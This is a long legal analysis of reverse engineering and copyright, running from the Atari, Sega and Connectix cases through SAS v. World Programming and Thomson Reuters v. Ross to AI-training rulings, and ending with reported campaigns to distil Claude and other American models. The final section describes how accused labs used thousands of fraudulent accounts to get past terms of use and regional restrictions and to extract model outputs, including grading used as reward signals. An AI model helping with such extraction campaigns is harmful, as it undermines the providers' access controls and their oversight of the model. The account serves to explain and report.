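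Atari might well have lost even if it had obtained its copy honestly. Like Nintendo's key, Rabbit shut down when it received a wrong message, which a program did not need to do to unlock the console. It also contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from its key in 1987. Rader treated these similarities as a separate ground for the injunction, because they suggested that Atari had copied Nintendo's expression as well as its method. Reinhardt later treated Sega's lock differently partly because it was only a few bytes of start-up code and four letters, whereas Nintendo's key was an original program and there were many other ways to generate a signal that would open the console.

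### What counts as an authorised copy

A copy is authorised if the copier obtained it legitimately, even without permission to study the program. Accolade and Connectix met this test because they had bought their copies, though neither Sega nor Sony had given such permission. In its summary of *Atari*, the U.S. Copyright Office describes the cartridges and consoles that Atari took apart as authorised copies and the source code as an unauthorised copy.

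Atari was also a Nintendo licensee when it requested the source code, but Rader did not base his ruling on a breach of that licence. The case does not settle whether someone who obtains a copy honestly loses fair use by studying it in breach of a contract.

The Ninth Circuit could have applied the authorised-copy rule in *Connectix* but did not. The Federal Circuit had been applying Ninth Circuit law, so its view did not bind the Ninth Circuit. Early in the project, a Connectix engineer had downloaded Sony's BIOS from the internet and disassembled all of it to test a tool he had written. The team began reverse engineering with this copy but dropped it when they found it was the Japanese version. Sony argued that the download alone justified an injunction. Canby did not decide whether the download was an infringement. He said it had played a minimal role at most, damages would compensate Sony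 adequately, and the public had a legitimate interest in Connectix's software. He still held that copying the BIOS from the purchased console was fair.

The two outcomes are compatible, because the source code Atari obtained helped it build its product and Connectix's download hardly did. But Canby's approach is more forgiving, since he asked how much the improperly obtained copy had contributed, while Rader's rule denies fair use to all copying from such a source. Rader also relied on the idea that fair use presupposes good faith, which the Supreme Court has since doubted in *Google v. Oracle*. Dropping that idea would not have fully cleared Atari, because Rader found that reproducing the source code without authority was itself likely to be an infringement, whatever Atari's motives.

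### Necessary for what?

Canby considered copying necessary if the engineers could not reach the program's functional elements without it. He did not require them to choose the method that involved the least copying. A Connectix engineer admitted that disassembly was sometimes merely the fastest way to fix a bug, but this did not matter because the other workable methods also required copies. Rader used stricter wording, writing that any reproduction of protected expression must be "strictly necessary" to find out what information in the work is free to use.

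The copier's business also did not have to depend on the copying. Accolade could have kept selling games for other computers or accepted Sega's licence terms. Reinhardt treated neither option as an alternative to disassembly, because he was asking how Accolade could learn what the Genesis required.

Whether copying was necessary therefore depends on how a court describes the copier's aim. Connectix's aim can be described in at least four ways:

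| Description of Connectix's aim | Was it necessary to copy the BIOS? |
|---|---|
| To sell a games console, or software that does the same job | No. It could have designed its own system, with its own games. |
| To run existing PlayStation games on a computer | Yes. Its software had to respond to those games as the BIOS did, and Sony had published little about how that worked. |
| To take customers from the PlayStation by running the same games | Yes, for the same reason, but a court might doubt that this is a legitimate reason. |
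| To reproduce the BIOS line by line | Yes, but the aim itself is to take protected expression. |

Canby chose the second description. The first is too general to be a useful test, because a competitor can nearly always make some other product. Accolade would have failed it too, because it already sold games for other computers. The fourth is too specific, because all copying would count as necessary under it. The second and third describe the same conduct, and Canby accepted that Connectix would take some of Sony's customers. He still considered the aim legitimate because he did not think Sony's copyright covered the ability to play PlayStation games.

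A similar choice arose in *Atari*, where Atari said that Rabbit needed the extra instructions to work with future Nintendo consoles. Rader upheld the trial judge's refusal to let Atari rely on speculation about the future, so the relevant aim was to unlock existing consoles. Accolade's engineers had also guessed that a later Sega device might need the apparently useless code, but they added it to their games only after a demonstration showed that the new console would not run them without it.

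Hwang's brief proposes a broader test for AI. It was filed after a trial judge declined to follow the software cases, and it supports Ross Intelligence, which trained a legal search engine on text derived from a competitor's case summaries. Hwang would allow copying that is "no more than reasonably necessary" to reach functional ideas or interfaces. For a search engine, he says, the functional elements include the statistical relationships between legal questions and the passages that answer them.

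The word "reasonably" has some support in *Connectix*, which did not require the engineers to find the method with the fewest copies. Treating statistical relationships in prose as functional elements would extend the case law much further. A game must meet definite requirements to run on a console, so a court can compare what the engineers copied with what they needed to know. But a developer can always learn more statistical relationships from more text, so it is hard to say when the copying has gone further than necessary.

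## SAS v. World Programming: imitating a program by watching what it does

Accolade and Connectix copied code because they had no other way to learn what a console required. World Programming Limited (WPL), a British software company, built a rival to a large statistics package from the American company SAS Institute without seeing or decompiling any of its code. WPL ran the package, looked at the results and wrote its own program to produce the same results. SAS Institute sued in England, North Carolina and Texas, and the litigation lasted from 2009 to 2023. This is probably the software dispute closest to distillation, because a distiller also works from inputs and outputs.

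### How WPL matched the outputs of SAS

The SAS System analyses large data sets. Its users write their instructions in the SAS Language, and over the years they had written thousands of programs in it, some of which took many years of work. A customer who changed supplier had to rewrite these programs in another language. WPL saw a market for cheaper software that would run those programs unchanged.

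*SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd* (Arnold, 2010), by the first English judge to hear the case, gives the fullest account of how World Programming (WPL) worked. Peter Quarendon, who had spent 29 years at IBM, founded the company with four colleagues in 2002. He believed from his time in the industry that imitating SAS was lawful as long as nobody copied its source code. WPL's programmers studied the published SAS manuals, which describe in detail what the software does (one runs to 7,886 pages) but not how the code does it.

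The programmers filled the gaps with the Learning Edition, a version of SAS for students. It had the same functions as the full system but accepted only small amounts of data. WPL bought twelve copies between 2003 and 2009, paying Amazon $125, £99.92 or $194.03 for each. A year's licence for the full system cost £3,200 on one personal computer and up to £200,000 on a mainframe.

The work followed a cycle:

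1. Run a program written in the SAS Language through the Learning Edition.
2. Run the same program through WPL's own product, the World Programming System (WPS).
3. Compare the two outputs.
4. Where they differ, change the code of WPS and run the program again.

Until late 2009 WPL's testing software did the first three steps automatically. The match had to be close, because customers regarded any difference from SAS as a bug. For example, statisticians have proposed at least ten ways to calculate a percentile, and SAS offered five of them. WPS had to offer the same five with the same default, or a customer's old program would have produced different numbers. WPL still had to write a lot of its own code. The procedure that calculates percentiles needed at least 5,000 lines, and Arnold accepted Quarendon's estimate that about 90% of the source code of WPS had nothing to do with the SAS manuals.

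In one instance WPL used the outputs directly. Its programmers had the Learning Edition generate data matching American zip codes to states, and put that data into WPS. They wanted WPS to give the same answer as SAS even where SAS differed from the official databases.

### The European ruling on what copyright covers

Before using the Learning Edition, a buyer had to click "Yes" to a licence. It allowed use for "non-production purposes only" and banned reverse engineering as far as the law allowed. Arnold found "non-production purposes" unclear. On balance, he read it as letting people use the software to learn SAS but not to produce anything, which meant that WPL had gone beyond its licence.

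This exposed WPL to a copyright claim as well as a contract claim. Under European law, a user needs the owner's permission to load or run a program if doing so makes a copy, which it normally does in the computer's memory. SAS Institute argued that WPL had no permission to run the Learning Edition in order to build a competitor. Arnold thought the law was too uncertain for him to decide alone, so he referred nine questions to the European Court of Justice.

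In *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012), case C-406/10, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the EU's Software Directive of 1991. Article 1(2) of the directive protects the expression of a program but not the ideas and principles behind it. The court held that source code and object code are expression, but that a program's functionality, the language its users write in and the format of its data files are not. It reasoned that if copyright covered functionality, owners could monopolise ideas and hold back technical progress.

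The Court of Justice limited this in two ways. A competitor who obtained the source or object code for the language or the file format and used it to write something similar could still infringe. Copyright might also protect the SAS Language as a work in its own right under a different directive. SAS Institute later tried to add that claim, but the High Court refused to allow it. Davey (2013), in *Reverse engineering and copyright in programming languages and data file formats*, reports the court's provisional view that neither languages nor file formats are likely to qualify.

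### Articles 5(3) and 6 of the Software Directive

The directive treats watching a program run differently from decompiling it, as Accolade did with Sega's games.

| | Article 5(3): observation | Article 6: decompilation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | Anyone with a right to use a copy of the program | A licensee, another person with a right to use a copy, or someone they authorise |
| What they may do | Observe, study or test how the program works while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing it | Reproduce the code and translate its form |
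| For what purpose | To find the ideas and principles behind any part of the program | To get information indispensable for making an independently created program work with others |
| On what conditions | The user must be entitled to load, run or otherwise handle the program in that way | The information was not already readily available, and the user decompiles only the parts needed |
| Limits on using the results | None in the article itself, but the user may not infringe the program's copyright | No use for other goals, no sharing except for interoperability, and no use in making or selling a program "substantially similar in its expression" |
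| Can a licence forbid it? | No | No |

Article 6 is stricter than the American reverse-engineering cases because it allows decompiling only for interoperability. But its last limit, in Article 6(2)(c), concerns expression. A company that decompiles a rival's program may make a product that does the same job, as long as it does not use what it found to write code that closely resembles the original. WPL had not decompiled anything, so the Court of Justice mentioned this limit only to explain that the right to observe a program does not include a right to infringe its copyright.

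Article 5(3) allows a user to study a program during acts that the user "is entitled to do", and the parties disagreed about what those words meant. SAS Institute said that a licence for learning did not entitle anyone to run the program for another purpose. WPL replied that the words refer to the type of act, such as running the program, whatever the reason for it. Arnold preferred WPL's reading, because otherwise any owner could override the article with a standard clause. The Court of Justice reached much the same result, holding that a customer whose licence permits loading and running a program may study it while doing so, even for a purpose outside the licence. Article 9 of the directive makes any contrary term void.

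When the case returned to London, Arnold applied this answer. The 1709 Blog (2013) reports that he found that WPL's use of the Learning Edition fell within Article 5(3) and that any licence terms forbidding it were void. The Court of Appeal agreed later that year. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal upholds High Court decision in SAS Institute* reports that the court held WPL could rely on the article even if it had used the software outside the terms of its licence.

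SAS Institute won one claim in England, over WPL's user manual, which had repeated a good deal of the wording of the SAS manuals although company policy was to avoid this. Arnold thought copyright left WPL's programmers free to use the SAS manuals as a specification of what to calculate, but the people who wrote WPL's manual had copied the wording itself.

### The price of breaking the licence in North Carolina

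SAS Institute had also sued in the United States, where no statute voided its licence terms. The trial judge rejected the copyright claim. According to Project DISCO, a technology policy site, she reasoned that SAS Institute was trying to protect the idea of a program that interprets the SAS Language. But she found WPL liable for breach of contract.

On appeal, WPL argued that "reverse engineer" meant recovering the source code, which it had never done. Wilkinson (2017), writing for a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited*, disagreed. Dictionaries define the term as examining a product to see how it works, usually to make a similar one. He added that the licence separately banned decompiling, so WPL's reading would have made the words "reverse engineer" redundant. He also rejected the argument that "production" has a special meaning among programmers,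 namely a live system rather than one under development. He held that WPL had committed a second breach by using the Learning Edition to create a commercial product.

A jury had assessed the damages at $26,376,635. It had also found that WPL obtained the licences by fraud and violated North Carolina's statute on unfair and deceptive trade practices. According to *SAS Institute Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (E.D.N.C. 2016), SAS Institute accused WPL's employees of misrepresenting the company's intentions, knowing that SAS would not license the software to a company building a competitor. The trade practices statute tripled the award to $79,129,905. Because the statute accounted for about two thirds of that sum, a user who broke similar terms without deceiving anyone might owe much less. Wilkinson noted that a breach of contract is not automatically a tort.

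WPL had to pay damages, but the judge refused to order it to stop selling WPS. At least $12 million of the jury's award already covered losses that SAS Institute expected after the trial. An injunction would probably have ruined WPL, which had only one product, and it would have forced WPL's American customers to replace software they relied on. A model developer who wanted a court to order an unsafe copy of its model withdrawn would have to show harm that money could not repair, which SAS Institute failed to do.

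WPL also argued that its victory in England should have ended the American case. Wilkinson found the two legal policies in "clear conflict" and saw no reason to let European law override a contract governed by North Carolina law. He did not discuss whether federal copyright law displaces such contract terms, which was an issue in the later dispute between OpenEvidence and Pathway. In 2020 the same court upheld orders protecting the award from challenges in British courts, according to AIPLA's *SAS $79 Million Win Shielded From UK Ruling by Fourth Circuit* (2020).

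The Fourth Circuit declared the copyright claim moot without deciding it, because SAS Institute sought only an injunction on that claim and the judges had already concluded that it would not get one. They also set aside the trial judge's ruling on the claim, which left SAS Institute free to bring it again.

### Who had to prove what in Texas

In 2018 SAS Institute sued WPL in Texas for infringing its patents and copyrights. It did not accuse WPL of copying any code. It eventually dropped everything except a claim about what it called Input Formats (the system's vocabulary and syntax) and Output Designs (the results of applying them to a user's data).

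The trial judge dismissed the claim, and the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal two to one in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023). Judge Reyna, writing for the majority, compared a program to a novel. The program's code is like the words on the page, and its nonliteral elements, such as its structure and user interface, are like the plot, the characters and the order of the chapters. Copyright can protect nonliteral elements, but the further an element is from the code, the harder it is to tell expression from ideas and methods.

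Many American courts separate the two with a test called abstraction-filtration-comparison. A court first divides the program into its structural parts. It then removes whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas, facts, material in the public domain and features that are standard in the field. Only then does anyone compare what remains with the rival's program. The Texas case ended at the second step, and it ended there because of the burden of proof, which moved between the parties twice:

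1. SAS Institute produced valid copyright registrations, which created a presumption in its favour.
2. WPL then had to show that the material it had allegedly copied was unprotected, and why. It proved that a 1976 version of SAS was in the public domain and that many current formats were the same or nearly the same. It also showed that anyone could use the SAS Language freely, and its expert testified that much of the rest was statistics or ordinary tables, graphs, fonts and colours.
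3. SAS Institute then had to identify the specific elements that were still protected. It kept arguing that the system as a whole was creative. Its expert had not filtered out anything, and the judge excluded his report as unreliable.

Reyna agreed that the claim, as SAS had presented it, could not go to a jury. He wrote that it was not enough for SAS to call the elements creative or to point out that it could have designed them differently. Because SAS had not shown that WPL took any protected expression, WPL won without a fair use defence, and the court did not apply the four factors that decided *Google v. Oracle*.

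Judge Newman argued in dissent that copyright can protect an original selection and arrangement of unprotected elements, and that the Fifth Circuit, whose law applied, had already protected an engineering program's input formats and output reports. She also thought the public-domain version was a weak answer to a claim about decades of later additions. WPL's expert had conceded that all the Input Formats he examined had changed since 1976.

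These are serious objections, particularly the last. The majority replied that SAS Institute had offered no evidence about selection and arrangement either. That answers the objections only by narrowing the decision to what SAS Institute failed to prove. The Federal Circuit did not hold that the look of a program's output is always free to copy, and an owner who listed the original features of its outputs one by one might do better.

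| | Copyright in the program | Terms of the licence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | SAS Institute lost because it did not identify protected elements | WPL owed about $79 million, tripled because of unfair trade practices |
| England, under EU law | WPL did not infringe, because functionality is not expression | Void where they forbade WPL to observe and test the program |

### How far the likeness to distillation goes

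WPL's cycle is very similar to black-box distillation. WPL and a distiller both send inputs to a system whose workings they cannot see, compare its outputs with those of their own system, and adjust their own until the outputs are close. They usually do this under a contract that forbids it. Wilkinson's reading of "reverse engineer" could even apply to a distiller bound by terms of use that ban reverse engineering but never mention training a model.

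A WPL programmer looked at a result, worked out the rule behind it and wrote code that followed the rule. The result itself normally stayed out of WPS. In distillation, by contrast, the student model trains on the saved answers themselves, and nobody works out the rule. WPL came closest to this with the zip codes, the last of six uses of the Learning Edition that Arnold listed. He provisionally thought that none of the six infringed copyright, "except perhaps the last". The Court of Justice did not deal with the zip codes separately, although one of Arnold's questions described them.

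The outputs also differ. SAS mostly returned numbers calculated from the customer's own data, and Arnold described the fixed phrases in its log file as "short and banal". A chatbot may return pages of prose or code. If copyright protects such an answer at all, the answer is more like the SAS manuals, whose wording WPL was not free to copy.

A distiller in Europe would also have trouble relying on Article 5(3) to escape a model's terms of use. The article protects a person with a right to use a copy of a program, and WPL had copies of the Learning Edition on its own computers. Someone who queries Claude or ChatGPT never receives a copy of the model. The distiller could reply that Arnold's concern about standard clauses applies equally to online services, but the article's wording does not support that argument. The distiller would also have to persuade a court that a model's weights, which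 come from training rather than from a programmer, are a computer program.

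## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: training a rival on a competitor's text

World Programming studied a rival's outputs but mostly kept them out of its product, whereas Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, trained an AI model on text it had taken from its competitor Thomson Reuters. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that this was not fair use. It was the first US appeals court to rule on whether training an AI model on copyrighted material can be fair use.

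### How Ross built its training data

Anyone in the United States may copy a court's opinions. Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, each linked to the passage it summarises. Under Westlaw's rules, editors keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but each headnote must make sense to a reader who does not have the opinion (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*).

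Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted a search engine that would answer a plain-language legal question with relevant passages from judicial opinions, and Ross had about ten million opinions to draw on. The engine never wrote anything itself. It had to learn which passages answer which questions, so Ross hired a company called LegalEase Solutions to prepare examples:

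1. A memo writer turned a Westlaw headnote into a legal question.
2. The writer added four to six passages from opinions and labelled each one great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
3. Ross's model trained on a machine-readable version of the memos, of which there were about 25,000.

Ross therefore got from Westlaw both the wording of many questions and the editors' judgement about which passage went with which point of law. Thomson Reuters won its case over the wording. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes for which the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. The trial judge compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of these headnotes.

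Suppose a judge wrote, "A man who keeps a key and comes and goes as he likes cannot say that the broken stair was none of his concern." An editor might summarise this in a headnote as "A landlord who retains a key and enters at will has a duty to repair the stairs." If a memo writer then asks, "Does a landlord who retains a key and enters at will have a duty to repair the stairs?", the writer almost certainly worked from the headnote. If the judge had used the editor's words, the question could have come from the opinion or the headnote.

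The copying took place in the memos, so Thomson Reuters did not have to prove that the finished search engine contained any headnotes.

Ross ran advertisements comparing its platform with Westlaw, and its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute. Some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 for copyright infringement and interference with its contracts. Ross closed the following year, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

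### What Warhol changed

The declarations Google copied served the same function in Android as in Java, but Breyer found the use transformative because Google used them to build a new platform. Two years later, the Supreme Court made that kind of argument harder to make in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023).

The photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol later based a series of prints and drawings on it. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to the publisher Condé Nast for a magazine cover for $10,000. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning, but the Court held by seven votes to two that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith, because she also licensed pictures of Prince to magazines.

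Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, told courts to look at the particular use the owner challenges. They ask how far its purpose differs from the original's and weigh that difference against the commercial nature of the use. If the two purposes are the same or very similar and the use is commercial, the factor will probably count against the copier unless there is some other justification for copying. She worried that a looser test would take away the owner's right to control adaptations, which was Thomas's complaint about *Google v. Oracle*.

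Sotomayor did not treat *Google* as wrongly decided. She described Android as a different computing environment from Java's and said the copying was also justified because programmers needed the familiar interface to use their skills. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, also relied on *Google*, where the Court had found a transformative use even though the copied code kept its old function. After *Warhol*, a developer that cites *Google* has to point to a new product and also explain why it needed the other company's material to make it.

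### The 2025 ruling for Thomson Reuters

Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting as the trial judge in Delaware, changed his mind about the case. In 2023 he left fair use to a jury, writing that Ross's work would be transformative intermediate copying under *Sega* and *Connectix* if Ross had described it accurately. In *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), issued on February 11, 2025, he admitted that he had reached the right view late and granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment on fair use, deciding the issue without a trial.

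He now followed *Warhol* on the first factor. *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes his finding that Ross used the headnotes "to create a legal research tool to compete with Westlaw". He found that this use had no further purpose or different character.

Ross replied that its users never saw a headnote, because the training process had turned the text into numerical data. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025), Bibas gave two reasons why *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Google* did not help Ross. Those cases concerned computer code, which is functional, while headnotes are editorial writing. The companies in those cases also had to copy code to make products work together, whereas Ross could have built its search engine without the headnotes.

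The second reason describes *Sega* and *Connectix* better than it does *Google*, which depended on the reuse of programmers' skills. But *Google* does not help Ross much on this point either, because Ross's customers had not learned to use headnotes in any comparable way.

Bibas counted the second and third factors in Ross's favour. On the fourth, he found that Ross threatened both Westlaw and a possible market in licences to train AI on the headnotes. He also rejected the argument that the public would benefit, reasoning that the public could already read the opinions for free and had "no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law."

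### The Third Circuit's reasoning

Ross appealed on whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether its use of them was fair. Montgomery-Reeves, writing for a three-judge panel, upheld Bibas on both questions. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

On originality, the panel relied on editors' choices about which points of law matter and how to put them, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). The panel did not go as far as Bibas, who had held that even a headnote that quotes an opinion verbatim has original value as an individual work. Ross objected on appeal, according to the legal news service Law360, that this makes a sentence copyrightable as soon as somebody lifts it from an uncopyrighted opinion. None of the 2,243 headnotes copied a court's words verbatim, so the panel did not need to decide the question and expressly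 left it open.

Ross's main argument about purpose was that it used the headnotes only as training material. The panel accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference, but looked at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool for the same purpose. The panel called this "minimally transformative, at best".

Ross also relied on the 2015 *Google Books* decision, in which another appeals court allowed Google to scan whole libraries for a search tool. The panel answered that searching books is a different purpose from reading them. Google's tool could also lead users to buy the books, the panel said, while Ross hoped its users would stop paying for Westlaw.

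The panel distinguished the software cases because the copying in them was necessary to reach functional elements that copyright does not protect. Ross could have written its questions from the ten million opinions it already had, but it used the headnotes because that was faster. Brinsa quotes the panel: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

Ross might fairly object that the Federal Circuit said much the same about Google, and the Supreme Court reversed it. But writing new declarations would have defeated Google's purpose, whereas Ross's customers would probably not have noticed if lawyers had written all the questions from scratch.

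Ross could have described its aim more narrowly, as training on questions that experts had already matched to the right passages. Copying from Westlaw would then look more necessary, because the matches were valuable and expensive to make. But Ross would still have needed only the matches, not the editors' wording, and it could have paraphrased the headnotes.

The panel was harder on Ross than Bibas had been about the amount it took.

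| Factor | Bibas in 2025 | The Third Circuit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Against Ross: a commercial tool that competed with Westlaw | Against Ross: the same ultimate purpose as Westlaw |
| Nature of the work | For Ross: the headnotes showed little creativity | Slightly for Ross: they were published and largely factual |
| Amount taken | For Ross: the public never saw the headnotes | Against Ross: it took more than it needed |
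| Effect on the market | Against Ross: harm to Westlaw and to possible licences for AI training | Against Ross: it was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market |

Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The panel replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross did not need to copy any, because the opinions were freely available and its purpose was not transformative. Breyer had measured Google's copying against the whole Java API, but headnotes do not depend on one another as the parts of an API do. A company that copies thousands of short texts will therefore find it hard to argue that it copied little by pointing to the size of the collection.

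This disagreement matters to AI developers because, on Bibas's approach, a developer gets some credit under the third factor for keeping the copied text out of its product, whereas the panel gave Ross none.

In a footnote, the panel described how Ross tried to get into Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after hearing that this would break Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a lawyer in solo practice to ask about an account, and another used a student account while hiding that he worked for a competitor. The panel said that if good faith still matters to fair use, which Breyer had doubted, this conduct counted against Ross. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for what LegalEase and a subcontractor had copied. A developer is unlikely to avoid responsibility for copying by hiring someone else to collect its training data.

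### Objections to the ruling

Authors Alliance, a group that promotes wide access to authors' work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the panel got the merger doctrine wrong and harmed fair use. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it, because protecting the wording would then create a monopoly on the idea.

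Headnotes are a plausible candidate for merger because there are few ways to state one point of law accurately in 800 characters while staying close to what the court said. But the 2,243 headnotes differed significantly from the opinions, so the editors clearly had some choice of wording, though perhaps not much. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* reports Thomson Reuters's answer that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated headnotes as copyrightable.

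Another objection comes from the work of Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, who has argued since 2009 that copyright protects authors against the communication of their expression to the public. On this view, a machine that copies a text without passing on its expression does the author no harm that copyright law addresses. Plagiarism detectors and search indexes are standard examples. Ross's search engine would seem to be another, since it showed its users only what judges had written.

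On this view, Westlaw lost customers because Ross offered another way to search public documents, not because anyone could read Westlaw's headnotes elsewhere. Canby reasoned similarly in *Connectix* when he refused to count Sony's lost console sales against fair use. The panel's description of the shared purpose as finding relevant law is open to the same criticism, because finding law is a function and Thomson Reuters owned only the words of its headnotes.

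Thomson Reuters replied that Ross's purpose was identical to its own and that Ross had marketed its product as a direct replacement for Westlaw. It also said that Ross had gone to LegalEase for the content after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, and that the copying harmed both Westlaw subscriptions and an emerging market in AI training data. The argument about training data is the weakest because, unlike the argument about replacement, it depends on lost licence fees and so risks the circular reasoning that Breyer warned against in *Google*.

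At the oral argument on June 11, 2026, the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a market substitute and whether its use was transformative, according to Ritti and Whitford (2026) in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*. Ross conceded that "at some level" the two products are the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

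Ross relied on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the Third Circuit had decided that April. UpCodes ran a searchable database of building codes and had republished word for word private technical standards that those codes incorporated. The court thought this was probably fair use because UpCodes was telling people "only what the law is". But the owner of the standards had also failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market, whereas law firms had left Westlaw for Ross.

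Sag's theory explains why many kinds of machine copying are harmless, and the panel's broad description of purpose could cover some of them. But Ross was a poor test of the theory because the company competed directly with Thomson Reuters, had a free alternative and could have avoided most of the trouble by having its contractors write their own questions.

On October 7, Ross asked the Third Circuit to give it until November 3 to request a rehearing by the full court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross then filed the petition, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". The petition appeared to be still pending in early December 2026. Ross has also said it intends to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors'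 *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

### Competing outputs from models that write

The panel stressed that the case was not about generative AI, meaning models that write text or make images. Even so, copyright lawyers expect parties to test the panel's reasoning almost immediately in the pending AI lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Two trial judges in San Francisco had already considered models that write text, in rulings issued two days apart in June 2025. In both cases, authors had sued a developer for training on their books.

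William Alsup, the judge who had presided over Oracle's case against Google, also heard *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He found that training Claude on books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". The authors who sued feared a flood of competing books. Alsup thought this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing works, and he did not think copyright protects authors from such competition. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books. Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

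In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also called the training highly transformative, but he rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a language model can quickly produce an enormous number of works. He reasoned that if these works flood the market for the kind of book the model trained on, they can harm an author's sales even when none of them resembles that author's book. He called this market dilution and expected it to defeat fair use in many cases. Meta won because the thirteen authors had presented almost no evidence of it.

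The U.S. Copyright Office had taken a similar view a month earlier in its report on AI training. It thought the wording of the fourth factor was broad enough to cover dilution, though it acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. It also said that using a large and varied collection to build a general model will often be transformative, while training on a particular type of work to produce material for the same audience is at best modestly so. The Office's opinion does not bind any court, but the Third Circuit's treatment of Ross fits it well.

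Chhabria's theory helps an owner only if the owner can prove that a model's output floods the market for its work. Thomson Reuters had simpler evidence in Ross's advertisements and the law firms that switched. A distiller that collects a rival's answers to sell the same service is closer to Ross than to Anthropic or Meta, which trained on books to make something other than books. The distiller's best way to distinguish the case may be to argue that a machine wrote the answers, whereas lawyers wrote the headnotes.

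## The campaigns to distil Claude and other American models

Thomson Reuters won partly because a judge could compare the wording of Ross's training questions with that of the headnotes. Nobody has published such a comparison for the Chinese companies accused of distilling Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. American developers and officials have published counts of queries and lists of the abilities they think the companies wanted. Only the accused companies have the training data that would show whether and how they used the models' answers.

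### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the accounts broke both its terms of use and its regional restrictions.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
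|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning; grading answers; censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four fifths | Agentic coding, tool use |

In agentic work, a model carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor as it goes.

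DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for a tiny share of the queries, fewer than the 200,000 in the Microsoft team's distillation experiment. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used some of its queries to have Claude grade answers against a rubric. This made Claude a reward model, which scores a student model's attempts during training. A student model trained this way learns from Claude's scores and may never be trained on its prose. Copyright would offer little protection against this, because a score contains hardly any expression.

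Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that saw the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also has some evidence of why MiniMax sent its queries. It noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to better models, so the timing is only suggestive by itself, but it is more persuasive alongside the repetitive, narrowly aimed prompts that Anthropic describes.

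### The government's accusations and Anthropic's larger numbers

In April 2026 the White House took up the accusation. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

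On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The table combines the advisory's account with the company-by-company summary in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

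| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | To train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | GPT-4o for Kimi K2, Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
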